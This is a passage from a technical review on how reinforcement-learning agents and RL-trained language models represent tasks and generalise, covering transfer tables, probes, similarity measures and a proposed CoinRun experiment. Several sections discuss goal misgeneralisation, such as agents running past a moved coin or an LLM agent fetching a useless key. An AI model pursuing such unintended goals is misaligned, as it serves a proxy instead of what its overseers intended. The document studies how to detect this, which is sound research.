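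Lyle and colleagues trace this to the targets that DQN's value estimates move towards, which change abruptly from state to state early in training. Fitting these targets teaches the network to treat states separately. The effect did not appear without rewards, so the labyrinth, with its single reward, may be a favourable case for DQN. The two studies also measured different things. States can have similar representations in one layer even when updates to the whole network affect them separately.

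Halvagal and colleagues also gave a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, written descriptions of a smaller maze in six formats. They found that the model represented states with the same best action similarly in all six. Its representations of symmetric states were clearly more similar to each other than to those of other states at the same depth only when the description made the maze's structure visible, and this was clearest when the maze was drawn as a tree.

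### Transfer between three Atari games

The researchers expected DQN's representations to transfer better, because a symmetry of one game may also hold in another, while an agent has to learn the right action for each state again. Walsh, Li and Littman give this some theoretical support in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. They studied agents that merge states on some tasks and reuse the merging on a new one. If the merging preserves only the best action, an agent that learns action values on the new task can settle on a poor policy. But they add that methods that search for a policy directly may still work, and PPO is closer to those. PPO's encoder also makes states similar without merging them completely.

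To test the prediction, Halvagal and colleagues trained agents on Breakout, Space Invaders or Pong for 10 million steps. They then gave each network a new head and trained it on one of the other games for up to 20 million steps. The table shows the average final scores with standard deviations. The runs were short, so the scores are not comparable with those in the earlier Atari tables.

| Agent | First game | New game | From scratch | After transfer | Change |
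|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Pong | Breakout | 4.2 ± 0.8 | 4.9 ± 1.4 | +0.8 |
| DQN | Space Invaders | Breakout | 4.2 ± 0.8 | 5.5 ± 0.1 | +1.3 |
| DQN | Breakout | Pong | 11.8 ± 1.4 | 12.7 ± 0.4 | +0.9 |
| DQN | Space Invaders | Pong | 11.8 ± 1.4 | 5.9 ± 1.9 | −5.9 |
| DQN | Breakout | Space Invaders | 19.3 ± 2.1 | 19.3 ± 3.0 | 0.0 |
| DQN | Pong | Space Invaders | 19.3 ± 2.1 | 20.2 ± 2.3 | +0.9 |
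| PPO | Pong | Breakout | 5.1 ± 0.4 | 4.7 ± 1.0 | −0.4 |
| PPO | Space Invaders | Breakout | 5.1 ± 0.4 | 5.1 ± 0.2 | −0.1 |
| PPO | Breakout | Pong | 2.1 ± 2.9 | −1.7 ± 0.6 | −3.8 |
| PPO | Space Invaders | Pong | 2.1 ± 2.9 | −2.1 ± 3.6 | −4.2 |
| PPO | Breakout | Space Invaders | 15.7 ± 0.3 | 15.2 ± 4.0 | −0.6 |
| PPO | Pong | Space Invaders | 15.7 ± 0.3 | 16.8 ± 1.5 | +1.1 |

DQN gained in four of the six cases and PPO in one, but each result comes from only three runs, and three of DQN's four gains are smaller than the standard deviation of the runs from scratch. The clearest gain is from Space Invaders to Breakout. QR-DQN, a refinement of DQN, had a similar mix of small gains and losses.

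DQN's largest change was a loss of half its score when it moved from Space Invaders to Pong. Halvagal and colleagues point out that the left and right halves of the screen mirror each other in Space Invaders, while the top and bottom halves do in Pong. This change in the direction of symmetry cannot fully explain the loss, because the direction also changes from Pong to Space Invaders and between Breakout and Pong, and DQN gained slightly in all three of those moves.

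The results also apply only to networks taken from early in training. When the researchers trained agents on the first game for 200 million steps, transfer was mostly neutral or harmful, though they ran this test only once per combination. They suspect that long training had made the networks less able to learn.

A larger study found little benefit from transferring DQN-type networks. Sabatelli and Geurts (2021), in *On The Transferability of Deep-Q Networks*, used the same procedure of replacing the last layer and retraining the whole network, with two refinements of DQN and about ten Atari games for each. They compared the areas under the learning curves:

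r = (area after transfer − area from scratch) / area from scratch

For one refinement, most values of r were close to zero, and the other had more losses than gains. Neither set of games included Breakout or Space Invaders, so the study does not contradict the individual results in the table. It does make a general advantage for value learning less likely.

Sabatelli and Geurts then investigated why transfer failed, using Catch, a simple game in which a paddle catches a falling ball. A DQN network trained on the ordinary game did much worse than a new network when the image was upside down (r = −0.48). The ordinary game is not symmetric from top to bottom, so training on it did not require DQN to learn that symmetry. More surprisingly, retraining the whole network with a new head did not reliably help even on the same game. In two of the four versions of Catch, r was below −0.2, although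 training only the new head on the frozen encoder worked in all four.

The encoders supported good policies when frozen, so missing information cannot explain these failures. Sabatelli and Geurts think a randomly initialised head and a trained encoder disrupt each other when both can change. The Atari test in the table also gave each trained network a new head, so differences in how DQN and PPO cope with this disruption could affect their transfer scores, regardless of their representations.

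### Changing the representation directly

DQN and PPO differ in many ways besides how they represent symmetric states, including how they explore and use old data. The SARSA agent helped separate the effects of these differences in the labyrinth, but the researchers did not include it in the Atari transfer test. The claim that representing symmetric states alike improves transfer therefore rests on a correlation between two types of agent, as Halvagal and colleagues acknowledge. They propose training PPO with an extra objective that makes it represent symmetric states alike. If its transfer scores then rose, with everything else unchanged, the representation would be the likely cause.

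*MDP Homomorphic Networks* (van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues, 2020) is an earlier paper that comes close to this test. It built known symmetries into a network by making it share weights between matching states and actions. The agents learned faster, but this result concerns learning one task, not transfer to another.

In *Continuous MDP Homomorphisms and Homomorphic Policy Gradient*, Rezaei-Shoshtari, Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained a policy-gradient agent to learn a homomorphism along with its policy. Methods that adjust the policy directly can therefore learn this structure if the training encourages it. What the agent learned also helped on new tasks in the same environment. But they transferred the actor, the critics and the homomorphism together, so the test does not show how much of the benefit came from the representation.

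## Language models trained by reinforcement learning: scores and internal change

The agents described so far began with random weights, so their representations came entirely from training on a task. A language model, by contrast, has already learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text before any reinforcement learning (RL). To apply RL, researchers treat the model as a policy whose actions are tokens. The model writes an answer, a program checks it and returns a reward, such as 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and an update makes the tokens of answers with higher rewards more probable. Because most of the representation forms before RL, the natural baseline is the same model before RL rather than a random network.

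Some researchers make these updates with PPO. Many use GRPO, a variant without a critic, which samples several answers to each question and compares each reward with the others:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

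Transfer also means something different for these models. A pretrained model can usually already follow instructions and do some arithmetic, so a new problem of a familiar type is a weak test of transfer. Researchers instead change the rules of the task, the subject or the tools. They usually compare RL with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce worked answers.

### New rules for a card game and a navigation task

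In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) first trained the 11-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-Vision with SFT. They then continued training the resulting model with either PPO or more SFT, using the same amount of computation for each.

In the card game, the model receives four playing cards and has to write an equation that uses each number once and equals 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated the new rule. In the navigation task, the model follows written directions through real streets. It trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and was tested with relative turns such as "slightly right". Other tests kept the rules and changed the images. The table gives the results in per cent. For the relative turns, this is the percentage of steps that were correct.

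| Task | Change in the test | Starting model | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text | New values for face cards | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards as images | New values for face cards | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation as text | Relative turns | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation with images | Relative turns | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Cards as images | Red suits instead of black | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
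| Navigation with images | Other cities instead of New York | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

RL improved all six scores, and further SFT lowered them all. But the gains under the new card rule were small, and the model still failed about 85 per cent of those games. These gains also depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from the checking program. RL raised the score on the text version by 5.99 points with ten attempts, but by only 0.48 with one.

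Chu and colleagues also scored how accurately the model read the cards from the image. Recognition accuracy and task success both rose during RL and fell during SFT. The recognition score partly separates errors in reading the cards from errors in arithmetic, but it is based on the model's written output, not its activations.

RL did not work without any SFT, because the model's answers were too long and disorganised to earn rewards. It also could not correct a model that had been given too much SFT, which kept applying the old card rule.

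### Replies that qualify the result

After SFT on compass directions, the model got only 1.3 per cent of steps right with relative turns, perhaps because it simply kept using the old words. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested this explanation with the same card game and with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained models with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", then tested them with prompts that replaced these words with numbers. A "fake" version asked for numbers but accepted only the old words. The table shows success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, in per cent.

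| Training | Original commands | Numbered commands | Larger grid, two boxes | Fake test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98 | 0 | 19 | 93 |
| SFT on answers, varied command names | 91 | 89 | 9 | 0 |
| SFT on written reasoning | 100 | 80 | 28 | 3 |
| SFT on written reasoning, varied command names | 100 | 98 | 40 | 0 |
| RL after a little SFT | 90 | 69 | 10 | 0 |

The model trained on plain answers could still solve the puzzles but did not follow the new instructions. Varying the command names in training fixed this, and written reasoning helped on harder puzzles. However, Lin and colleagues took the examples of written reasoning from a model they had first trained by RL on each task, so these results do not show that SFT can work without RL. They also picked each method's best checkpoint by its average score on the tests themselves.

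*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) tracked scores on the card game throughout training. Llama's score under the new rule peaked at checkpoint 140 of SFT, then declined until SFT ended at checkpoint 1,100, even as its score under the training rule improved. RL recovered part of what later SFT had lost but rarely beat the early peak. In a broader test, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 55.3 on tasks outside mathematics at its SFT peak, 51.1 at the end of SFT and 54.6 after RL. This comparison somewhat favours SFT, because the researchers used the test scores to find the peak, and a designer facing unknown tasks would not have those scores.

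The amount of data matters too. In the usual comparison, SFT uses one correct answer per question, while RL learns from several attempts. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, gave SFT as many answers as RL used. There were about 138,000, of which about 98,000 had wrong final results. After training on mathematics, the SFT model did about as well as the RL model on other reasoning tasks. The best mixture of data did better than RL, but 90 per cent of it came from the RL-trained model. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) likewise proposes filtering the SFT data to narrow the gap between SFT and RL in models that process images.

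Hou and colleagues suggest that larger datasets help because they contain more rare solution methods. They used a language model to label the methods in each answer, and found that models trained on more answers used the rare methods more often in new subjects. Their explanation resembles the CoinRun result, where more varied training levels improved scores on new ones.

### Mathematics training and shifts in the representation

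These replies mostly compare scores. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, also measured how much training changed the model internally. They first compared more than 20 published models and found that those trained with RL on mathematics usually kept or improved their other abilities, while those trained with SFT often lost some. The published models differed in many other ways, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment.

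Three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base were trained on the same mathematics questions. One used GRPO, with rewards for correct answers. The other two learned from a larger model's correct answers, one from answers written with its long "thinking" mode on and the other from answers written with it off. The table shows some of the scores.

| Test | Before training | SFT, thinking on | SFT, thinking off | RL |
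|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting false content) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

RL improved every score in the table. SFT also improved the mathematics, science and planning scores but lowered the other three. HaluEval requires yes-or-no judgements, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. A score of 2.3 probably means that the scoring program did not accept the form of most answers, so it is weak evidence that the model lost the ability to judge.

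Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with an index, the average relative gain on a group of other tests divided by the average relative gain in mathematics. This index can be misleading when a starting score is low. The model trained with thinking off has an index of 741.5 per cent for other reasoning tasks, compared with 79.6 per cent for RL. The higher figure is due to ACPBench, where the starting score was 10.7. Without that test, the index would be about −25 per cent.

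To measure internal change, they ran the same questions through the model before and after training and recorded the activations in each layer. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, to reduce each layer's activations to two coordinates. They then averaged the coordinates over questions and layers to get one central point, z, for each model. The shift is the distance between the two points:

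shift = ‖z_after − z_before‖

The table compares the shifts with the average score on tests that need little reasoning, such as IFEval and HaluEval. The model averaged 45.7 on these tests before training.

| Training | Shift, mathematics | Shift, other reasoning | Shift, little reasoning | Score, little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, thinking on | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 | 21.1 |
| SFT, thinking off | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 | 29.0 |
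| RL | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 | 53.2 |

On mathematics, the RL model and the SFT model with thinking on had similar MATH500 scores, but the RL model's activations shifted less than half as far.

However, the size of the shift predicts scores poorly on the tests that need little reasoning. On these tests, the same two models shifted almost equally, yet one scored 32 points higher. The SFT model with thinking off shifted three times as far as the one with thinking on, and it scored better.

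One reason may be that the measure records only how far the average moved. If training moved every activation by the same amount in the same direction, the shift could be large while the distances between questions stayed the same. Representational similarity analysis, as used in the labyrinth, subtracts the average first and would show no change.

Huan and colleagues also measured changes in the output, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new token probabilities p and the old ones q:

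KL = Σ p × ln(p / q), summed over possible tokens

On MATH500, the measured divergence was 0.372 for SFT with thinking off and 0.084 for RL. On IFEval, the values were 0.283 and 0.019. For comparison, if a model was equally likely to write either of two tokens, moving the probabilities to 90 and 10 per cent would give a divergence of 0.37, and moving them to 70 and 30 per cent would give 0.08.

One way SFT may do harm is by carrying words from mathematical reasoning into unrelated tasks. When asked for a short resignation email, an SFT model changed its ranking of 158 tokens, many of them reasoning words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", while the RL model changed its ranking of 14. This effect would help explain the low scores on tests that expect a brief answer in a fixed form, but the email is only one example.

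### Why a smaller change may not be the cause of better transfer

Huan and colleagues' results support the claim that RL changes the model less than SFT does, at least for this model and these training sets. Testing whether this smaller change is why RL transfers better requires experiments that vary the amount of change directly.

*RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets, whichever method trained it. With suitably chosen target answers, SFT matched RL's balance between learning and forgetting. This suggests that the balance depends on which answers a model learns from rather than on whether it learns by reward or imitation. But the divergence measures changes in outputs, not representations, and a model that forgets less does not necessarily improve on tasks it has not seen.

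Lin and colleagues tested the claim more directly by adding a penalty during SFT for moving the weights away from their starting values. In Sokoban, the strongest penalty raised Llama's success with numbered commands from 0 to 62 per cent but lowered its success with the original commands from 92 to 77 per cent. Varying the command names instead gave 91 per cent on both. In the card game, the same penalty cut success under the training rule from 71 to 15 per cent, and success was only 7 per cent when face cards counted as 5. Keeping the weights close to their starting values can therefore help, but it can also prevent the model from learning the task.

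After training, Jin and colleagues split each weight matrix into a set of directions (singular vectors) and the strength of each direction (singular values). Restoring the strengths from the early SFT peak made almost no difference. Restoring some of the directions brought back part of Llama's performance under the new card rule, but changed Qwen's little. This links Llama's loss of performance to particular changes in its weights, but does not show that smaller changes are generally better.

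A common cause could also explain both observations. In RL, the model learns from its own answers, which were already fairly probable, so training needs to change less and may disturb fewer other abilities. This fits Hou and colleagues' data, in which, with one answer per question, training on answers from the RL-trained copy of the model transferred better than training on answers from a stronger model. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) cites further work in which SFT on answers close to the model's own reduced forgetting. Researchers could separate the explanations by measuring representation shifts in Hou and colleagues' best SFT models. If those models changed more than the RL model but transferred better, good transfer would not require a small shift.

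### Agents that use tools

RL can lower a model's performance outside its training tasks. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) used four text environments: an online shop, Sokoban, household tasks and a simulated science laboratory. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by RL in one environment at a time and tested it in the other three. In early experiments, success in the unseen environments fell as success in the training environment rose.

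The size of the loss depended on the training environment. Training on Sokoban preserved more success in the laboratory than training on household tasks, although the household tasks look much more like laboratory work. Training in environments with more detailed observations and harder planning generally preserved more. Four environments are too few to establish that pattern, but Liu and colleagues also added irrelevant details to the observations, which improved transfer without changing the task. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that training on several environments also helps.

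*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) tested agents trained on recorded examples of tool use. Their scores often dropped sharply when only the interface changed, while agents without this training were much less affected on average. This matches the failure with renamed commands in Sokoban.

In *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026), agents learned to operate computers through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning (RL). RL did not improve their success rate on new tasks from the training environments, which was 37.3 per cent before RL and 36.0 per cent after. The benefit appeared on outside benchmarks, where RL raised the net gain over the original model from 93 tasks to 129, so testing only in the training environments would have missed it.

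RL also reduced the share of episodes with a very long response from 24.3 to 9.1 per cent. On three outside benchmarks, the RL agent gained more than the SFT agent after step 40. Part of the RL agent's advantage may therefore come from working more steadily through long tasks, which would not require a better representation of the screen.

### Maps and goals in a language model agent

An agent may also fail a task because it misrepresents its surroundings, even though it pursues the right goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for such cases in GPT-OSS-20B, prompted to navigate grid mazes. As in the labyrinth test on a prompted model, they did no training of their own, so the results describe the finished model but don't show what RL changed in it.

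The model saw the whole maze as text and chose one move at a time. Its moves were less often optimal in mazes that were larger or had more walls, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. With the door removed, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, which would make this behaviour similar to goal misgeneralisation but milder.

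They then trained probes to reconstruct the maze from the model's activations just before it began to reason. For each cell, a small neural network predicted whether it held a wall, open space, the agent or the goal. It was right for about 70 to 76 per cent of cells, depending on the size of the maze. A linear probe was right for only 39 per cent in 11-by-11 mazes, another case of a simple probe missing information that is present. The estimated positions of the agent and the goal were, on average, less than two cells from the true ones.

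Another probe estimated the number of steps to the goal, with an average error of 3.16 steps before the model reasoned and 2.67 afterwards. Accuracy in decoding the map fell from 75 to 60 per cent after reasoning, while the next move became easier to predict. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the representation from the layout of the maze towards the choice of action.

To relate the maps to the model's behaviour, the researchers worked out the best moves on each reconstructed map. On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on its map, as were 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze. Some apparent failures could therefore be sensible moves based on an inaccurate map.

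But the real maze predicted the model's moves better than the reconstructed maps did at almost every maze size, so many of the errors in the maps may come from the probe rather than the model. With only four possible moves, some of the model's mistakes would also match a wrong map by chance.

The researchers also tried to change the model's moves by copying in activations from a maze with the agent or the goal in a different place. Copying one layer at a time never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, even at positions where the probes could decode the map. Copying all layers at once did change it, but only at the tokens describing the maze or those immediately before the answer. The information that determines the move is therefore probably spread over many layers, even though a probe can decode the map from a single layer.

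## How to repeat the CoinRun experiment with representations measured

Cobbe and colleagues measured how CoinRun scores change with the number of training levels, and later researchers examined the representations inside a few similar networks. No one appears to have trained many CoinRun agents and measured both scores and representations in each without relying on human ratings. Doing so would take more work than comparing scores, so it is worthwhile only if the extra measurements reveal something the scores don't.

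### The case for measuring

Agents can get the same score for different reasons. The four hypothetical agents each averaged 5.5 points on new CoinRun levels, but they needed different fixes, and their returns did not show which fix each one needed.

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example, with agents that look for food and water in arenas while avoiding predators. Some of the agents also learned to predict their own position. Agents without this extra task did worse in large arenas but not in small ones, probably because they could not work out where they were, which matters more in a large arena. The reward curves did not show this reason. In another comparison, removing most of the weights from the agents' memory left their scores about the same but sometimes made their position easier to decode.

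Measurements may also reveal possible failures that no available test level triggers. Before anyone published the experiment with the moved coin, *Understanding RL Vision* had noted that the coin and the wall could share the credit for a high value. That was a reason to test levels where the two are apart, though the paper did not predict that agents would run past the coin. The evidence that measurements can give early warnings is still limited to hints like this one.

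Witty and colleagues called for such experiments on Atari agents, and *200 COP in MI* called for them on CoinRun. In *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, Evan Hubinger suggests training agents where several simple goals explain the reward equally well, then testing them where the goals conflict. Hubinger also asks whether researchers can definitively separate how an agent's abilities generalise from how its goal does. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want researchers to analyse behaviour and network activity together, starting with behaviour.

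### Would better behavioural tests be enough?

A sceptic could reply that researchers need better tests of behaviour, not measurements of activations. Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, offer one of the best examples. They divide an agent's shortfall in a test environment into a part due to the encoder and a part due to the head, using only returns:

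recognition regret = R_full − R_head

decision regret = R_head − R_old

R_old is the trained agent's return in the test environment. R_head is the return after training a new head there on the frozen encoder, and R_full is the return of a complete agent trained there. If these are 5.5, 8.5 and 9.5, the decision regret is 3.0 points and the recognition regret is 1.0, so most of the loss comes from the head.

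Hüyük and colleagues tested the method on agents whose weaknesses they had chosen in advance. In small mazes, the agent had to unlock a door. During training, the door's colour always matched its location, but in the test every door was grey. In Pong, the researchers added decorative images beside the game and a bar that counted frames. They hid parts of the screen from some agents to control what each could learn. The table gives the average regrets, on a scale where the maximum is 1.

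| Test | What the agent could see | Recognition regret | Decision regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with grey door | Everything | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| Maze with grey door | Door's colour but not its location | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| Maze with grey door | Door's location but not its colour | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Pong from new starting states | Only the frame counter | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Pong with new decorations | Game and decorations, no counter | 0.00 | 0.64 |

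All these agents did almost perfectly in training. The method usually attributed failure to the encoder when the encoder lacked the necessary information, and to the head when the encoder had kept irrelevant details along with the necessary information. The division between encoder and head was less reliable for the maze agent that saw everything, whose recognition regret had a standard deviation of 0.39.

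The regrets also showed why one attempted fix failed. Reducing the size of that maze agent's representation lowered its decision regret, but the encoder began to rely on colour and the recognition regret rose, so the total regret did not improve.

Any repeat of the CoinRun experiment should include this method, but other measurements are still needed. The method is a form of frozen transfer, so it already tests the representation. However, it cannot distinguish an agent that jumps short from one that seeks the wall, because both have a good encoder and a head that chooses the wrong actions. Researchers also need the right test environment first, because the wall-seeking agent has no regret until someone moves the coin. Hüyük and colleagues also compared distances between representations to show which mazes an encoder represented similarly.

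A newer behavioural method aims to identify the moments at which an agent goes wrong. Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026), in *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, use families of tasks in which an agent must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Each task shifts the start or the goal by a fixed distance. A planner supplies successful and failed runs for the first few tasks, and a neural network, the certificate, learns to give every state a number that meets four conditions:

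- it is zero or more in safe states;
- it falls at every step until the agent reaches the goal;
- it is lower in each task than in the task before;
- it is negative in unsafe states.

The researchers then run other agents on later tasks and count the states that violate a condition. In tests with simulated cars and robot arms, agents with fewer violations solved more of the unseen tasks. Unlike a success rate, the violations also show where an agent stopped making progress.

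Part of this correlation holds by definition, because every step after a collision counts as a violation. The accompanying proof covers the planner's runs but not the certificate's values on new tasks. The method also needs an ordered series of tasks and still requires running each agent on the test tasks. In CoinRun, a certificate trained on ordinary levels could score any movement to the right as progress, so a run past a moved coin could satisfy it. If an agent hit a monster, the certificate could show when the agent went wrong, but not whether the agent had detected the monster.

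Behavioural tests should come first. They take less work, and a model based on training history can already predict many of an agent's preferences. Measuring representations is worthwhile only if it distinguishes agents that these tests cannot, or predicts a failure before the tests reveal it.

### Probes that succeed on anything

A probe can be accurate even if the agent has learned nothing. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, studied simulated robots that learned from recorded runs to reach a requested place in a maze. A probe trained to predict travel distances scored between 0.997 and 0.999 on a learned representation of the goal, but it scored just as well on the goal's raw coordinates and on a random transformation of them. A strong probe can compute the distances from any input that identifies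 the goal's position.

Sakib and colleagues therefore used a measure that involves no training. They described each goal by its distances from a set of landmarks, and estimated the distance from the agent to the goal as

estimate = smallest value of (distance from landmark to agent + listed distance from landmark to goal)

If one landmark is 3 steps from the agent and 6 from the goal, and another is 5 steps from the agent and 2 from the goal, the estimate is 7. The researchers could then add errors of known size to the listed distances and see whether the agents did worse.

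On a large maze, one kind of damage to the representation partly reversed the order of distant goals but lowered success by only 5 to 6 percentage points, which was within the uncertainty. With one training method, agents succeeded 32.2 per cent of the time with the learned representation, 30.0 per cent with exact distances and 31.9 per cent with random numbers that only identified each goal. Adding the same kind of random code for the agent's own position more than doubled its success.

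A better representation helped once the network could use it. Changing how the network combined the goal with the agent's position raised success with exact distances from 30.0 to 63.2 per cent, but raised success with the learned representation only to 36.1 per cent. These agents received coordinates instead of images, so the results may not carry over to CoinRun. They still show that an accurate measure of a representation may not predict performance, because performance also depends on the rest of the network.

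### Similarity scores and feature rank

Researchers often compare two networks with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is close to representational similarity analysis. The linear version is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y are tables of activations from the two networks, with one row per state, one column per feature, and each column's average subtracted. The symbol ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of squared entries. Identical representations score 1, and unrelated ones score close to 0 if there are enough states.

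*Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) showed that a single data point can change CKA sharply. According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), they took two identical representations and moved one data point in one of them. CKA fell almost to zero, although the classes were as easy to separate as before.

The CKA formula uses sums of squares, so large activations dominate it and one distant point can outweigh all the others. If two identical representations cover 10,000 states and have 256 equally variable features, moving one typical state far enough away in one of them would lower their CKA from 1 to about 0.0016.

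*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) found that a single outlier could also collapse the scores of measures that compare which states are each other's nearest neighbours. Using ordinary distance instead of the dot product usually prevented this. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) checked several measures against how networks behave and found that CKA tracked errors on unfamiliar data poorly. Orthogonal Procrustes, which rotates one representation to match the other and measures the remaining difference, did well on most of the paper's tests.

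Feature rank, another common measure, estimates how many independent directions a representation uses. Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL*, define the effective rank as the smallest k for which

(σ₁ + … + σ_k) / (σ₁ + … + σ_D) ≥ 0.99

where σ₁ to σ_D are the strengths of the D directions, from largest to smallest. If the strengths are 90, 9, 0.9 and 0.1, the first two make up 99 per cent of the total, so the rank is 2.

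Earlier work had linked a falling rank to poor performance. Gulcehre and colleagues found the same link among Atari agents that differed in only a few training settings. When they included more kinds of network and a wider range of settings, the link disappeared and almost reversed. The activation function, for example, can change the rank without changing the score. In another comparison, agents trained to copy recorded actions had a higher rank than DQN agents but were less robust to random disturbances.

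Rank is still a useful warning sign. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, notes that a collapse to a very small rank reliably identifies agents that have learned too little. *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that rank and score rose together on difficult Atari games, but that rank alone did not determine the score.

Poorly trained agents can distort any of these measures. An agent that plays at chance may encode little about its training levels only because it has learned almost nothing. Comparing agents on the states each visits is also misleading, because a strong CoinRun agent sees the ends of levels while a weak one mostly sees the beginnings. Their activations would differ even if their encoders were identical.

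### A proposed design

In this proposed experiment, researchers would train 35 PPO agents with the 15-layer network from 2019, five for each of seven training-set sizes: 100, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 levels. Each agent would train for 256 million steps, as in the original experiment.

The five agents for each training set size would have different random seeds and different training levels. For each seed, the larger training sets would contain the smaller ones, so all seven agents with that seed would share 100 training levels. This would make it possible to compare how well different networks identify the same levels.

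Each agent would then play 10,000 episodes on new levels, as in the original, choosing actions by sampling. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the margin of error would be less than 1 percentage point. To compare scores with chance, the researchers would normalise them as Procgen does, but use the average return of random play on those levels as the minimum. If random play averages 3.28, an agent that averages 5.5 has a normalised score of 0.33. They would also report the score of an agent trained with blank images. Any agent that collects the coin on fewer than 90 per cent of its training levels would need more training before the researchers analyse it.

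The agents would also play levels with the coin moved, and the researchers would keep separate counts of the episodes in which the agent takes the coin, reaches the end without it, dies or runs out of time.

To measure representations, the researchers would run every network on the same 10,000 images from 1,000 other held-out levels. The images would come from random play, a script that runs right, and a few agents outside the main 35. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that most versions of CKA became stable at about 10,000 images. That study used photographs, and game images are more alike, so the researchers should repeat each calculation on random halves of the set to check that the results are stable.

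Each explanation of failure needs its own measure:

- **Failure to detect hazards.** A probe predicts whether a monster or saw is just ahead of the character, using labels from the game's internal record. The researchers calculate its accuracy separately for each backdrop, in case some backdrops hide the monsters.
- **Memorised levels.** A classifier identifies which of the 100 shared training levels an image comes from, and another does the same for 100 new levels. If their accuracies are 60 and 25 per cent, the difference of 35 points is the sign of memorisation, because differences in layout make any set of levels partly identifiable. Images for training and testing each classifier must come from different episodes, since neighbouring frames are nearly identical.
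- **Wrong actions.** The researchers train a new head on the frozen encoder and measure how much the score on new levels improves.
- **Another goal.** A probe locates the coin, and the researchers compare the agent's action probabilities on pairs of images that differ only in where the coin is.

The researchers would run the same probes and classifiers on five untrained networks. If a probe is just as accurate on their activations, its accuracy doesn't show what the agent learned in training. The researchers should try both a linear probe and a small neural network, since a linear probe can miss information in the activations and a neural network may compute the answer itself.

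### Interventions on the trained agents

Probes show what information is available, so the experiment also needs to test what the agent uses. Following Hüyük and colleagues, the researchers would freeze each encoder and train a new head for 25 million steps. For comparison, they would retrain the whole network for the same number of steps and train new heads on untrained encoders. They would run all three kinds of training twice, once on new ordinary levels and once on new levels with moved coins, and test the resulting agents on levels outside both sets.

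The other intervention would remove the directions that identify training levels. A linear classifier for 100 levels can use up to 99 directions, and deleting that many from a 256-number representation would probably damage everything else it encodes. The researchers could instead delete the ten most informative directions. As a control, they would delete ten others along which the activations vary just as much but which carry little information about the level.

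The table shows which results would support each explanation.

| Explanation | Measurements | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Does not detect hazards | Hazard probe no better than on untrained networks | New head helps little; retraining the whole network helps a lot |
| Memorised its levels | Training levels much easier to identify than new ones | Deleting level directions lowers the training score but hardly changes the score on new levels |
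| Chooses wrong actions | Hazard and coin probes accurate; little extra level information | New head recovers most of the lost score; deletion has little effect |
| Pursues another goal | Coin probe accurate, but moving the coin barely changes the actions | Agent reaches the end without the coin; new head trained on moved coins collects them |

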